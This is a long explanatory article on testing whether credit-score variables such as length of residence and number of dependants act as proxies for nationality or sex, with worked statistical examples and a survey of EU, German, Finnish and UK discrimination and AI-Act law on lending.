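
P(group | surname, area) = P(group | surname) × P(area | group) / the sum of the same product over all groups

If half the people with a surname belong to a group, and 2% of that group live in an area compared with 0.5% of everybody else, then someone with that surname in that area has an estimated 80% probability of belonging to the group. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. That assumption fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another.

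Names are a poor guide to nationality. The naturalised woman and her newly arrived cousin in the first section could have the same surname and live in the same street, but only the cousin is a foreign national. First names are usually a more reliable guide to sex, but less so when a name is used for both sexes or is rare in the country the lender's list of names comes from.

Even a fairly accurate estimate of nationality can distort the result. Suppose a method correctly labels 160 of the 200 foreign nationals in the example but also labels 80 of the 800 citizens as foreign. If these errors are unrelated to length of residence, the adverse impact ratio appears to be 0.63. Each labelled group now includes members of the other, so the measured difference between them shrinks.

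Errors can also exaggerate the gap. If the method never mislabels a citizen but misses 40 long-settled foreign nationals, perhaps because they have taken a spouse's surname, the ratio appears to be 0.26. Xin and colleagues describe both effects in regressions that use estimated race. Mislabelling tends to shrink differences, but errors related to neighbourhood and income can increase or reduce them. Earlier mortgage studies they review also found errors in both directions.

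An estimate is hard to correct without knowing which people the method misclassifies. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that names and addresses generally allow only a range for the true gap. A lender could check the method on a smaller group of applicants whose nationality it knows, as long as that group resembles its other applicants.

Some researchers compare areas instead of individuals. Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, relate the credit scores of about 500,000 people in North Carolina to the racial composition of their postal areas. They use figures for mortgage applicants as well as residents, because people who apply for credit may differ from residents in general. Even so, area data cannot show whose scores are low. In an area with many foreign nationals, some or even most of the low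 scores could belong to citizens.

Small groups make the results of every method less certain. If a lender approves 90% of citizens and 16 of 20 foreign nationals, the adverse impact ratio is 0.89. Two more refusals would lower it to 0.78, below the four-fifths threshold. The lender can get larger groups by combining several years of applications or several nationalities. But combining nationalities can hide a problem if EU citizens who need no permit do well and applicants on temporary permits do badly.

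## How to tell a proxy from a genuine predictor of default

Length of residence can correlate with nationality, affect people's scores and still help predict default in ways that nationality does not. To find out whether it does, the lender compares default rates among borrowers who have the same nationality but different lengths of residence. For the number of dependants, it compares default rates among borrowers of the same sex who have different numbers of dependants.

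### Comparing borrowers within the same group

In the thousand-applicant example, a model without nationality adds 3.1 percentage points to the predicted risk of anyone with short residence. Among people of the same nationality, the gap is 1 point (5% against 4% among citizens, 8% against 7% among foreign nationals), so about a third of the 3.1 points comes from length of residence itself and the rest from nationality.

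The lender can fit separate models to citizens and foreign nationals, or fit one model to everybody with nationality as an extra input. It needs nationality only for this test, not for scoring applicants. Both methods give 1 point here, because short residence raises the risk equally in both groups. If short residence added 2 points for foreign nationals and nothing for returning citizens, the joint model would add about 1.2 points for everyone with short residence, which is wrong for both groups. Only separate models, or a joint model that lets the effect vary by nationality, would reveal the difference.

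However, separate models need a lot of data. The example has only 30 citizens with short residence, of whom one or two would default. A lender would need about 6,700 citizens with short residence, and as many with long residence, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between default rates of 4% and 5% at the usual significance level. The lack of a significant difference within groups in a small sample is weak evidence that the variable is only a proxy.

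A lender can test some variables in only one group. No citizen has a residence permit, for example, so a lender can test only among foreign nationals whether the months left on a permit predict default. It cannot separate the effect of needing a permit from the effect of being a foreign national.

### A US credit score re-estimated by race, sex and age

Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, applied this test to the data and model from the Federal Reserve Board's 2007 report. The data combined the credit records of 301,536 people in June 2003 and December 2004 with Social Security records of their sex, date and place of birth, and their race if they had stated it. Nearly 80% had a matching Social Security record.

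Avery and colleagues use "disparate impact" to mean that a variable predicts default because it acts as "a surrogate for group membership", and not because it predicts default within any group. Their definition is narrower than the legal doctrine of the same name, so a variable can pass their test and still lower one group's scores a great deal.

They kept the model's variables but re-estimated its weights in eight ways. For race, they used only non-Hispanic white people, or everybody with race as an extra input. For sex, they used only men, only women, or everybody with sex as an extra input. For age, they added age as an input and used people aged 32 to 61, people aged 40 and over, or everybody. They then scored the whole sample with the new weights, as if everyone belonged to the same group.

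| Group | Original mean score | Change after re-estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | 25.7 | +0.1 (race) |
| Non-Hispanic white people | 54.2 | +0.1 to +0.2 (race) |
| Women | 50.2 | less than 0.1 either way (sex) |
| Men | 49.2 | less than 0.1 either way (sex) |
| People under 30 | 32.4 | −0.3 to −0.5 (age) |
| People aged 62 and over | 67.7 | +1.2 to +1.4 (age) |

The 28.5-point gap between Black and white people hardly changed. The variables therefore predicted default among white borrowers in much the same way as in the whole population, and the gap came from differences in people's credit records. This test cannot show why those records differ.

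Avery and colleagues traced the changes by age to one variable in the scorecard for clean files, the average age of a person's accounts. The most common range was 16 to 33 months among people under 30 and 110 to 152 months among people aged 62 and over. In the original model, moving from the lower range to the higher one multiplied the odds of good repayment by about 2.1. Once the model accounted for age, the same move multiplied the odds by about 2.6. Account age predicts repayment better among people of the same age than in the population as a whole, so leaving out age had made the weight on account age too small.

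Account age is therefore a genuine predictor of default when tested against age, but a variable that passes the test for one characteristic can still give inaccurate predictions for people with another. Recent immigrants already repay better than their scores predict, and correcting the weight on account age for borrowers' age lowers those scores slightly further.

None of the eight re-estimations compared immigrants with one another, so they do not show how well account age predicts default within that group. The data also lacked nationality, length of residence in years, time at address and number of dependants. The researchers used their own model, though its average scores for most groups were within about two points of those from two commercial scores.

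### The input accountability test

Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a stricter test in *Algorithmic Accountability*. They illustrate it with a 1977 US Supreme Court case about minimum height and weight requirements for prison guards. Guards need strength, and tall people are stronger on average, but a height requirement rejects women who are strong enough and accepts tall men who are not. The test therefore splits height into a part that reflects strength and a remainder. If the remainder correlates with sex, the employer should stop using height.

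For credit, the target is the applicant's ability to repay. The test has two steps:

variable = constant + α × target + remainder

remainder = β₀ + β₁ × group

The variable passes if β₁ is zero.

Suppose a lender with 500 female and 500 male applicants wants to use whether applicants have dependants in its credit scores. It measures ability to repay by disposable income, the money left each month after tax, living costs and debts.

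| Disposable income | Women with dependants | Men with dependants | Everyone with dependants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 180 of 300 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 52% |
| High | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 28% |

The first step predicts a 52% chance of having dependants for everyone with a low disposable income and 28% for everyone with a high one. That would mean 212 women and 188 men with dependants, but 260 women and 140 men actually have them. The average remainder is +0.096 for women and −0.096 for men, so the variable fails. Among applicants with a high disposable income, women would lose points twice as often as men.

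If the shares were 52% and 28% for both sexes, the variable would pass, even though more women (212) than men (188) would lose points. Under the test, a difference between groups is acceptable if it follows from a difference in ability to repay.

A test that treats disposable income as a complete measure of ability to repay can reject a variable that predicts default even among people of the same sex or nationality. Parents with a high disposable income may default more often than childless people of the same sex and income, perhaps because they lose earnings when a child is ill. Having dependants would then be a genuine predictor, but it would fail the test because disposable income doesn't capture that risk.

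The choice of target can decide whether a variable passes the test. In the first section's example of a genuine predictor, 12% of recent arrivals and 6% of long-settled people default, whatever their nationality. If the lender uses actual repayment as the target, length of residence fails, because 58% of the foreign nationals who repaid are recent arrivals, compared with 9% of the citizens who repaid. If the lender could use each person's true risk, length of residence would match the target exactly and pass. Actual repayment is a very noisy measure of risk, since most high-risk borrowers repay, so nearly every variable that differs between groups would fail against it. Bartlett and colleagues recommend repeating the test with other measures of the target, such as estimates based on borrowers' cash flow.

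In a 2020 presentation, Bartlett and Morse tried the test on 307,321 loans that an Eastern European lender made for purchases in shops. They used financial variables such as income, debts, past payments and credit bureau scores as the target. The number of children did not significantly predict default. Women had on average 0.006 fewer children than men with similar finances, a negligible difference but statistically significant in a sample this large.

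Researchers removed three of the 37 variables in a model for predicting default: being in a non-civil marriage, giving an employer's phone number, and the size of an earlier loan relative to the price of the goods. The AUC fell only from 0.743 to 0.741. They kept the variable for drivers and security guards, although they noted that it discriminated against men. Their version of the test therefore protected only women. Their target also included credit bureau scores. If those scores already misjudge a group, the test counts that error as part of the group's ability to repay.

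### The routes from migration to default

A causal diagram shows why a variable might predict default. Each arrow means that one thing influences the next.

```
came from abroad → insecure job → default
came from abroad → few savings → default
came from abroad → no local credit record → expensive loan → default
came from abroad → short length of residence → lower credit score
```

An insecure job or a lack of savings can make it harder for anybody to repay. A missing credit record can cause default only indirectly, by leading a lender to charge more and so raising the payments. Length of residence has no arrow to default in this diagram, so it earns points only because it is a sign of these other factors. If newcomers also defaulted more often for other reasons, such as leaving the country, the diagram would need an arrow from short residence to default, and part of the weight given to length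 of residence would reflect a genuine cause of default.

*Decomposing Discrimination* (Rajamanickam, 2026) applies causal mediation analysis to credit decisions, dividing the difference between two groups among the causal routes that produce it. In the thousand-applicant example, foreign nationals' average risk is 3.6 percentage points higher than citizens'. If insecure jobs explain the whole effect of nationality, they account for 3.0 of these points and short residence for the other 0.6. In that case, a lender could reduce the weight on short residence from 3.1 points to 1 by adding job security to its model, without recording anyone's nationality.

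Whether a lender may use a route depends on more than its size. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* describes an approach called fair inference, which sorts the routes into legitimate and illegitimate ones. Savings are probably the easiest to defend, because they help anyone to keep paying after losing a job. Job security is more contentious because, although a borrower with an insecure job is a greater risk, a score that uses job security passes on the disadvantage if employers discriminated against migrants. The route through missing records is the hardest to defend, since the borrower may have repaid loans abroad for twenty years and what the lender charges causes some of the defaults.

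Causal definitions of proxy discrimination leave a similar choice to people. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) defines a proxy as a variable influenced by the protected characteristic that "we choose to label as a proxy". In the *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020), a decision is free of proxy discrimination if it stays the same whatever value one gives the proxy:

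P(Y | do(R = r)) = P(Y | do(R = r′))

Here, Y is the decision, R is the proxy, and "do" means setting R's value rather than observing it. Any variable that can change a lending decision fails this test once somebody has labelled it a proxy, even if it predicts default well within every group. Lenders can therefore use the definition to enforce a judgement about length of residence, but they have to reach that judgement by other means. They also need a correct causal diagram, and they seldom know, for example, whether insecure jobs lead to low savings or low savings force people to accept insecure jobs.

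### Is predictive value enough?

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed a rule that would have let lenders defend a model by showing that it predicts risk and that its inputs are not substitutes for a protected characteristic. Bartlett and colleagues object that almost any correlation with risk would satisfy this standard. A lender could give a lower score to everyone in a neighbourhood whose residents default slightly more often than average, including those who are creditworthy.

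The accidental proxy in the first section also predicted default among all borrowers taken together, so a lender should at least have to show that a variable predicts default within groups.

Bartlett and colleagues would exclude a variable that penalises creditworthy members of one group more than those of another, even if it genuinely predicts default. They accept that excluding such variables may make a model less accurate, but argue that it gives lenders a reason to look for more direct measures. For instance, a lender that could not score dependants might measure disposable income directly.

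The argument against exclusion is that a lender using any imperfect predictor turns away some people who would have repaid, and a lender with less information may turn away more of them. Avery and colleagues opposed a ban on account age partly because they expected it to reduce accuracy a lot. The Board's 2007 results, however, suggest that the loss would be small.

A model can also predict well overall but misjudge the risk of whole groups. In *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues studied 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019. They reasoned that if a lender prices risk accurately, its loans to each group should be about equally profitable. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

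The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same variables, without race or sex. The model overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. As in the earlier examples, leaving out the characteristic favoured the higher-risk group. The platform had estimated race and sex from names and addresses, so the true differences may be somewhat larger or smaller.

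Coots and colleagues used profits because default rates can mislead. Suppose a lender estimates everyone's risk of default correctly and approves all applicants whose risk is below 10%. If most approved citizens have a risk of about 3% and most approved foreign nationals a risk of about 8%, the two groups' default rates will differ, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

### What repayment records leave out

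Lenders know who defaulted only among the applicants they approved, and this can reverse the result of a within-group test. Suppose again that half of the foreign nationals in the thousand-applicant example have insecure jobs, which add 6 percentage points to their risk. Recent arrivals then have a risk of 5% with a secure job and 11% with an insecure one. Suppose also that loan officers approved all the long-settled foreign nationals, whose average risk is 7%, but only the recent arrivals with secure jobs, and did not record job security. Among approved foreign nationals, short residence then seems to lower the risk by 2 points, although it raises the risk by 1 point among all foreign nationals who applied.

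Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021) partly got around this problem in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*. A British high-cost lender assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners by rotation, so chance largely determined whether an applicant got a strict or a lenient one. The researchers compared the examiners to estimate what happened when the lender approved borderline applicants, whom a strict examiner would have refused.

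Dobbie and colleagues found that borderline immigrant applicants brought the lender £570 more in long-run profit than borderline native-born applicants, or nearly four times as much. This suggests that examiners had been too strict with immigrants. However, the researchers found no sign of bias when they used short-term default, the measure by which the lender judged its examiners. Immigrants were more likely to default early than native-born applicants with the same expected long-run profit.

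A lender could therefore find that length of residence genuinely predicts early default, and still lose good customers by including it in a credit score. However, the study examined decisions made by people, not by a scorecard. Profit is also an imperfect measure of ability to repay, because a high-cost lender may earn more from a borrower who struggles for months than from one who repays at once.

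Past lending can also create the pattern a model later learns. A loan of €10,000 over four years costs about €235 a month at 6% interest and €294 at 18%. If lenders charged recent arrivals the higher rate for having no local credit record, some would default because of the extra €59 a month. This would happen to returning citizens and foreign nationals alike, so length of residence would pass the within-group test. The lender could check for this effect by comparing default rates between recent arrivals and long-settled people with the same income and monthly payment.

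Even a variable that predicts default in every group may need different points in each. In the car loan study, for example, having three or more children raised the odds of a bad loan much more among women than among men. A mother who lives with two children and a father who pays maintenance for two may both enter "2" on a form that counts everyone they support. The father owes a fixed sum each month, while the mother's costs vary and she may have to work fewer hours. Even if the number of dependants predicts default among both women and men, the lender still has to check, separately for each sex, whether borrowers who gave the same answer default at the rate its score predicts.

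## What European law asks of residence and family criteria

A European court decides whether a lender's use of a variable is indirect discrimination, without needing to decide whether the variable is a proxy. Two EU directives prohibit indirect discrimination in services, including loans. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers racial and ethnic origin, and a 2004 directive covers sex.

### The test for indirect discrimination

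An applicant has to identify a neutral criterion and show that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. If the evidence is strong enough for a court to presume discrimination, the lender must show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is a suitable and necessary way of achieving it.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has lived in the country for less than five years. The criterion is neutral, since it also excludes citizens who have just returned from abroad. Of the lender's 1,000 applicants, 50 are of Kurdish origin. Thirty of them and 38 of the other 950 applicants arrived within the past five years, so the rule excludes 60% of the Kurdish applicants and 4% of everyone else. This puts the Kurdish applicants at a clear disadvantage.

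Smaller gaps are harder to judge, because EU law has no threshold like the four-fifths rule. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition. The Court did not think this gap was large enough by itself, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time.

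Limiting losses from unpaid loans is a legitimate aim. To show that the five-year rule is a suitable way to achieve it, the lender needs evidence that length of residence predicts default. Without that evidence, a court would have good reason to reject the rule.

A lender that refuses all recent arrivals will find necessity the hardest part of the legal test to meet. Even in the first section's example of a genuine predictor, 88% of recent arrivals repaid their loans. The lender could identify many of those who would repay by checking their job security or their credit records from abroad, or it could offer recent arrivals smaller loans. Deducting a few points from an applicant's score, which a good payment record can offset, would be easier to defend.

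A penalty for dependants can disadvantage either women or men, depending on how the lender defines a dependant. Suppose that 1,000 single people apply for loans, half of them women, and that 100 of them have children at home. If these parents resemble lone parents in the UK, about 87 are women. A deduction for having children at home would then affect 17% of the women and 3% of the men. A different definition can shift the disadvantage to men, so an applicant needs to know the lender's definition before deciding whether there is a case.

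The lender could argue that it deducts points for children because they cost money. If an affordability check already covers those costs, the lender must show some further risk to justify the deduction.

### Country of birth in Jyske Finans

The Race Equality Directive does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, or treatment that results from the legal status of non-EU nationals. To rely on the Directive, a foreign national who is refused a loan under a five-year residence rule must therefore show that the rule disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Jyske Finans* (2017) shows that this can be difficult.

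Ismar Huskic, who was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. He and his Danish-born partner took out a car loan from Jyske Finans. Their driving licences showed their birthplaces but not their nationality. The lender's rules required a copy of the passport or residence permit from anyone born outside the EU and the four countries of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), so it asked Huskic for one but asked his partner for nothing more. The Danish Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but considered the discrimination direct.

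The EU Court found neither direct nor indirect discrimination. It reasoned that country of birth alone cannot establish ethnic origin, which depends on many factors, such as language, religion, culture and traditions. It also said that one cannot assume every country has only one ethnic group. It therefore concluded that the lender had not treated Huskic differently as a direct result of his ethnic origin.

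The Court held that indirect discrimination requires a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin. Huskic's side argued that, whatever his own ethnicity, the rule favoured people of Danish ethnicity. The Court rejected this because the rule applied equally to everybody born outside the EU and EFTA. It required a "specific concrete comparison", not a general claim that country of birth affects some ethnic groups more than others. Because it found no discrimination, it did not consider whether rules against money laundering could justify the check.

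This reasoning blurs the difference between direct and indirect discrimination. The fact that country of birth does not determine ethnic origin is a good reason to reject a claim of direct discrimination, but not one of indirect discrimination, because the ban on indirect discrimination exists for criteria that match a protected group imperfectly. The judgment also gives lenders an odd incentive to apply such criteria more broadly. A rule that burdens people from one country may put one ethnic group at a disadvantage, but a lender that extends the burden to most of the world can argue that it has singled nobody out.

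The Court had some reason to be cautious. If every disadvantage for people born abroad counted as ethnic discrimination, the directive's exclusion of nationality would have little effect. Huskic also had to provide only one more document, and he lost a case that relied on country of birth alone, without evidence about any particular ethnic group. A claimant with such evidence could succeed. In an earlier case, *CHEZ* (2015), the Court was much more receptive to a claim about an electricity company that had placed its meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district.

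A later dispute over Danish housing law has made the position less certain. The law allows special measures in public housing areas where most residents are immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court, concluded in February 2025 that this category was ethnic even though it included many ethnic groups. In December 2025, the Court accepted that the law could discriminate by ethnic origin and left the Danish courts to decide whether it did.

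Length of residence is less closely linked to ethnic origin than country of birth is. Unlike Huskic, the Kurdish applicants in the example have statistics about their own group. But if the five-year rule also excluded 60% of applicants of Indian, Syrian and Brazilian origin, the lender could cite *Jyske Finans* and argue that the rule affects newcomers in general.

### Article 6 of the Consumer Credit Directive

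Consumers have had a second legal protection against discrimination since 20 November 2026, the date from which member states must apply their national rules under the new Consumer Credit Directive (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 Article 6* (2023) requires member states to ensure that the conditions for obtaining credit do not discriminate against consumers legally resident in the EU because of their nationality or place of residence. It also covers the grounds in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including sex, ethnic origin, language and age. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them.

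Non-EU nationals gain most from Article 6, which protects legally resident consumers whatever their nationality. In *Answer for question E-000321/25*, Albuquerque (2025), replying for the European Commission, points to the general ban on nationality discrimination in Article 18 of the EU's founding treaty. But the EU Court held in *Vatsouras* (2009) that this ban does not apply to differences in treatment between EU citizens and nationals of other countries.

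Length of residence differs from place of residence. Two neighbours in Hamburg have the same place of residence, even if one has lived in Germany for eight months and the other for forty years. A lender could therefore argue that Article 6 does not restrict the use of length of residence, particularly as the article does not mention indirect discrimination.

The stronger argument for including length of residence is based on nationality. In *Sotgiu* (1974), a case about an Italian employee of the German post office, the EU Court held that the ban on nationality discrimination covers hidden forms, which can include a residence criterion. If Article 6 also covers hidden nationality discrimination, a lender must justify a five-year residence rule, because the rule excludes foreign nationals far more often than citizens. The courts have not had time to settle the question, but this broader reading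 seems more likely to prevail, since a lender could otherwise evade Article 6 by asking about years of residence instead of nationality.

A lender's justification would probably resemble the one for indirect discrimination, though "duly justified by objective criteria" is looser than "appropriate and necessary". The exception could allow some criteria that apply only to foreign nationals. For example, a lender might refuse a four-year loan to someone whose residence permit expires in 14 months. Under a strict reading, it would need to show that such borrowers often leave without repaying, and that the expiry date predicts this better than the borrower's job or record of permit renewals.

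Article 6 of the directive does not limit place of residence to country, so it appears to cover differences between regions of the same country too. The directive's preamble, in a text published by the Council of the European Union (2023), states that lenders do not have to offer services in areas where they do no business. The directive excludes mortgages, which have their own directive, so a recent arrival may have weaker protection when buying a flat than when borrowing for a car.

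Article 6 adds less protection against the use of dependants as a criterion. Article 21 of the Charter does not name family status, but its list of grounds begins with "such as". An applicant could therefore argue that the list also covers family status, though a claim based on sex would be safer.

A directive binds member states, so a refused applicant generally needs a national rule to sue a private bank. Germany passed its implementing act on 12 May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge*, 2026). The act's amendments to the German Civil Code contain no general ban on discrimination by nationality or place of residence. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, as passed in 2006, covers ethnic origin and sex but not nationality. An applicant may therefore have to ask a German court to interpret more general provisions in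 line with Article 6.

Under the German act, the information lenders use to assess creditworthiness must be relevant, accurate and necessary, and must concern income, spending or other financial and economic circumstances. This clearly allows a lender to ask about people the applicant has to support. Length of residence is less clearly covered, although the lender must also consider other factors relevant to whether the borrower is likely to repay. Lenders may not take information from social networks, and when they refuse a loan, they must tell the applicant without delay. The ban on address data in scores, mentioned earlier, comes from a different law, section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act.

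The German act also prohibits using special categories of personal data for ordinary consumer loans. These categories include ethnic origin but not sex or nationality. The EU Court held in 2022 that data can belong to these categories even if they reveal a sensitive trait only by inference. But length of residence alone would not reveal ethnic origin under the reasoning in *Jyske Finans*.

### Sex, family and the limits of statistics

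Under EU law, a lender cannot justify direct discrimination by sex with accurate statistics. The leading case, *Test-Achats* (2011), concerned insurance. A 2004 directive allowed member states to let insurers charge women and men different premiums if reliable data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. A Belgian consumer organisation challenged this exception, and the EU Court struck it down with effect from 21 December 2012 because an exception without a time limit conflicted with the directive's aim of equal treatment.

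In guidelines issued in December 2011, the European Commission said insurers may still use factors that correlate with sex if these are risk factors in their own right. A car insurer, for example, may charge more for a powerful engine even if men drive more powerful cars on average. It may not use the driver's height or weight, since these would only stand in for sex.

The guidelines do not cover credit, but their distinction between genuine risk factors and proxies for sex is useful there. The number of dependants resembles engine size if it is a genuine predictor of default, but body weight if it is only a proxy for sex. Even a genuine predictor is not automatically lawful. If it puts women or men at a particular disadvantage, the lender would have to show that the points it deducts are necessary.

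Lenders have less freedom to take pregnancy into account, because the 2004 directive classes less favourable treatment for pregnancy or maternity as direct sex discrimination. A lender that counted an unborn child as a dependant and deducted points for it would probably break this rule, even if pregnant borrowers defaulted more often.

*Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, by the non-profit organisation AlgorithmWatch, describes a case that shows how a tribunal can deal with a lender that relies on group statistics. In July 2015, the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area who was trying to buy building materials online. It had found no missed payments in its own records or in the credit register, and it had not asked about his income. The refusal depended on a score that an outside company had calculated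 using his age, sex, first language and place of residence.

The company awarded points according to how common poor credit records were in each group. Men received fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. The applicant would have obtained the loan if he had been a woman or had spoken Swedish as his first language.

In April 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal ordered Svea Ekonomi to stop this practice or face a €100,000 fine. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the tribunal found multiple discrimination and that the size of the threatened fine reflected how serious the discrimination was. Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should set its credit criteria. It said it would appeal but never did, so the decision became final.

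The tribunal also considered it impossible to infer anyone's ability to repay from where they live, even with statistics. This goes too far, because default rates can differ between areas and lenders can measure the difference. The better reason for the decision is that the lender refused a man without looking at his own finances. AlgorithmWatch concludes that lenders may still calculate a score for someone without an individual credit history, but may not refuse credit on that basis alone.

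This reasoning could help recent arrivals, who often have no local credit history. A lender that refused one of them solely because they had not lived in the country long, without asking about income, would be acting much as Svea Ekonomi did. However, the Finnish score used sex and language openly, so the tribunal did not have to decide how to treat a neutral variable that correlates with them. The Finnish Non-Discrimination Act also goes beyond the EU directives by expressly protecting nationality and family relationships. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the decision.

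### The United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, defines race to include nationality, which the Race Equality Directive leaves out, as well as colour and ethnic or national origins. A foreign national refused under a five-year residence rule can therefore compare foreign nationals with British citizens, without proving anything about ethnic origin. Under the Act, several racial groups can also count together as one, which removes much of the difficulty Huskic faced.

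In *Orphanos v Queen Mary College* (1985), a Cypriot student had to pay higher fees because he had not lived in the European Community for three years. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the residence condition indirectly discriminated by nationality and that the college could not justify it. Parliament has since replaced the statute the court applied. A bank, unlike the college, could also try to justify such a condition with evidence about default.

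The 2010 Act exempts periods of residence that legislation or a government minister requires. A bank that sets its own five-year rule cannot use this exemption and must show that the rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, a test close to the EU's.

Migration status has weaker protection than nationality. In *Taiwo v Olaigbe* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that employers who had exploited workers because of their precarious immigration status had not discriminated by nationality, since many foreign nationals in Britain do not have a precarious status. A lender that deducts points for a permit about to expire could use this argument against a claim of direct discrimination. It would still have to justify the deduction against a claim of indirect discrimination, because British citizens never lose points for an expiring permit.

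The number of dependants is not a protected characteristic in Britain, so a parent would normally claim sex discrimination. The table shows which traits each law covers in applications for ordinary consumer loans.

| Law | Nationality | Ethnic origin | Sex | Family status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Race Equality Directive | no | yes | no | no |
| EU directive of 2004 | no | no | yes | pregnancy and maternity only |
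| Article 6 of the EU Consumer Credit Directive | yes | yes | yes | arguable |
| Finnish law | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equality Act 2010 (Britain) | yes | yes | yes | pregnancy and maternity only |

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness or calculate their credit scores count as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. In the original text, the duties for these systems apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

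The developer of a scoring system must examine the system's training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Before first using the system, a lender must assess its likely effects on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. The lender must also tell applicants that it uses the system.

None of these duties prohibits using length of residence or number of dependants as an input, and the Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A lender could find that its score disadvantages recent arrivals, record this in its assessment and keep using the score, unless discrimination law forbids it. An applicant who obtains the assessment in court could use it as evidence.

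The AI Act allows developers to use special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. Sex and nationality are not special categories, so testing a score with them requires only an ordinary legal basis under data protection law. Lawyers disagree about whether a simple scorecard is an AI system, so a score that adds up published points may fall outside the Act even though a complex model using the same variables would fall within it.

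### How far applicants can obtain an explanation

An applicant can hardly challenge a variable without knowing that the lender used it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Credit bureaus used to argue that they only supplied a number and lenders made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU Court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision. As a paper of the German Bundestag notes, this applies only under certain conditions, mainly that the lender relies heavily on the score.

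In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The credit bureau could meet this duty by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but sending a complicated formula would not be enough. A bureau that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

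On the invented scorecard, an applicant who arrived 18 months ago, has no dependants and gives the same other answers as in the first section scores 85 points and is refused. A useful explanation would show the applicant that length of residence decided the case, since two years of residence would have raised the score to 97, still a refusal, and ten years to 110, an approval.

German courts have disagreed about how much a credit bureau must reveal, and when. In LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court required the bureau to explain which data affected the score, how, and with what weight. It held that general information about the method was not enough and that trade secrets did not defeat the claim.

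On 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA, Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a narrower view of when this right arises. SCHUFA had already sent the claimants their stored data and recent scores, with the types of data used and the associated default risks, but they wanted to know more about the scoring method (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to provide further details. The Federal Court overturned those orders because the Dresden court had not properly examined whether the scores had led to any decision with serious consequences (Bergmann, *SCHUFA-Score*, 2026). The four cases must return to Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

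The Federal Court made it easier to prove that a score was decisive. If SCHUFA sends a score to a company and the company refuses a contract shortly afterwards, courts will presume that the score was the reason, so the applicant does not need the company's internal records. But the judgments do not settle how detailed SCHUFA's explanation must be.

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people must suffer a concrete disadvantage before they can find out how the score works. Recent arrivals, for example, may want to know how their short history affects their score before they apply for a flat or a loan. They can already learn much of this from the points SCHUFA publishes for its new score, but not for the older scores that many companies still use.

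The new Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers the right to ask the lender for human intervention if their creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. The right applies whether or not the score was decisive. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the main elements of a decision made using a high-risk AI system, but only where other EU law does not already provide one.

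All these explanations concern one person's score. An applicant might learn that ten years of residence would have secured the loan, but not that the same criterion excluded 60% of foreign nationals and 2% of citizens. Showing a particular disadvantage usually requires information about other applicants, which the lender holds. In *Meister* (2012), the EU Court held that equality law did not entitle a rejected job applicant to the employer's information about the successful candidate. It added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count as evidence of discrimination. The directives on race discrimination and on sex discrimination in services have similar rules on proof, so a refused borrower could make the same argument against a lender that will not reveal its approval rates.

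## What United States law asks of residence and family criteria

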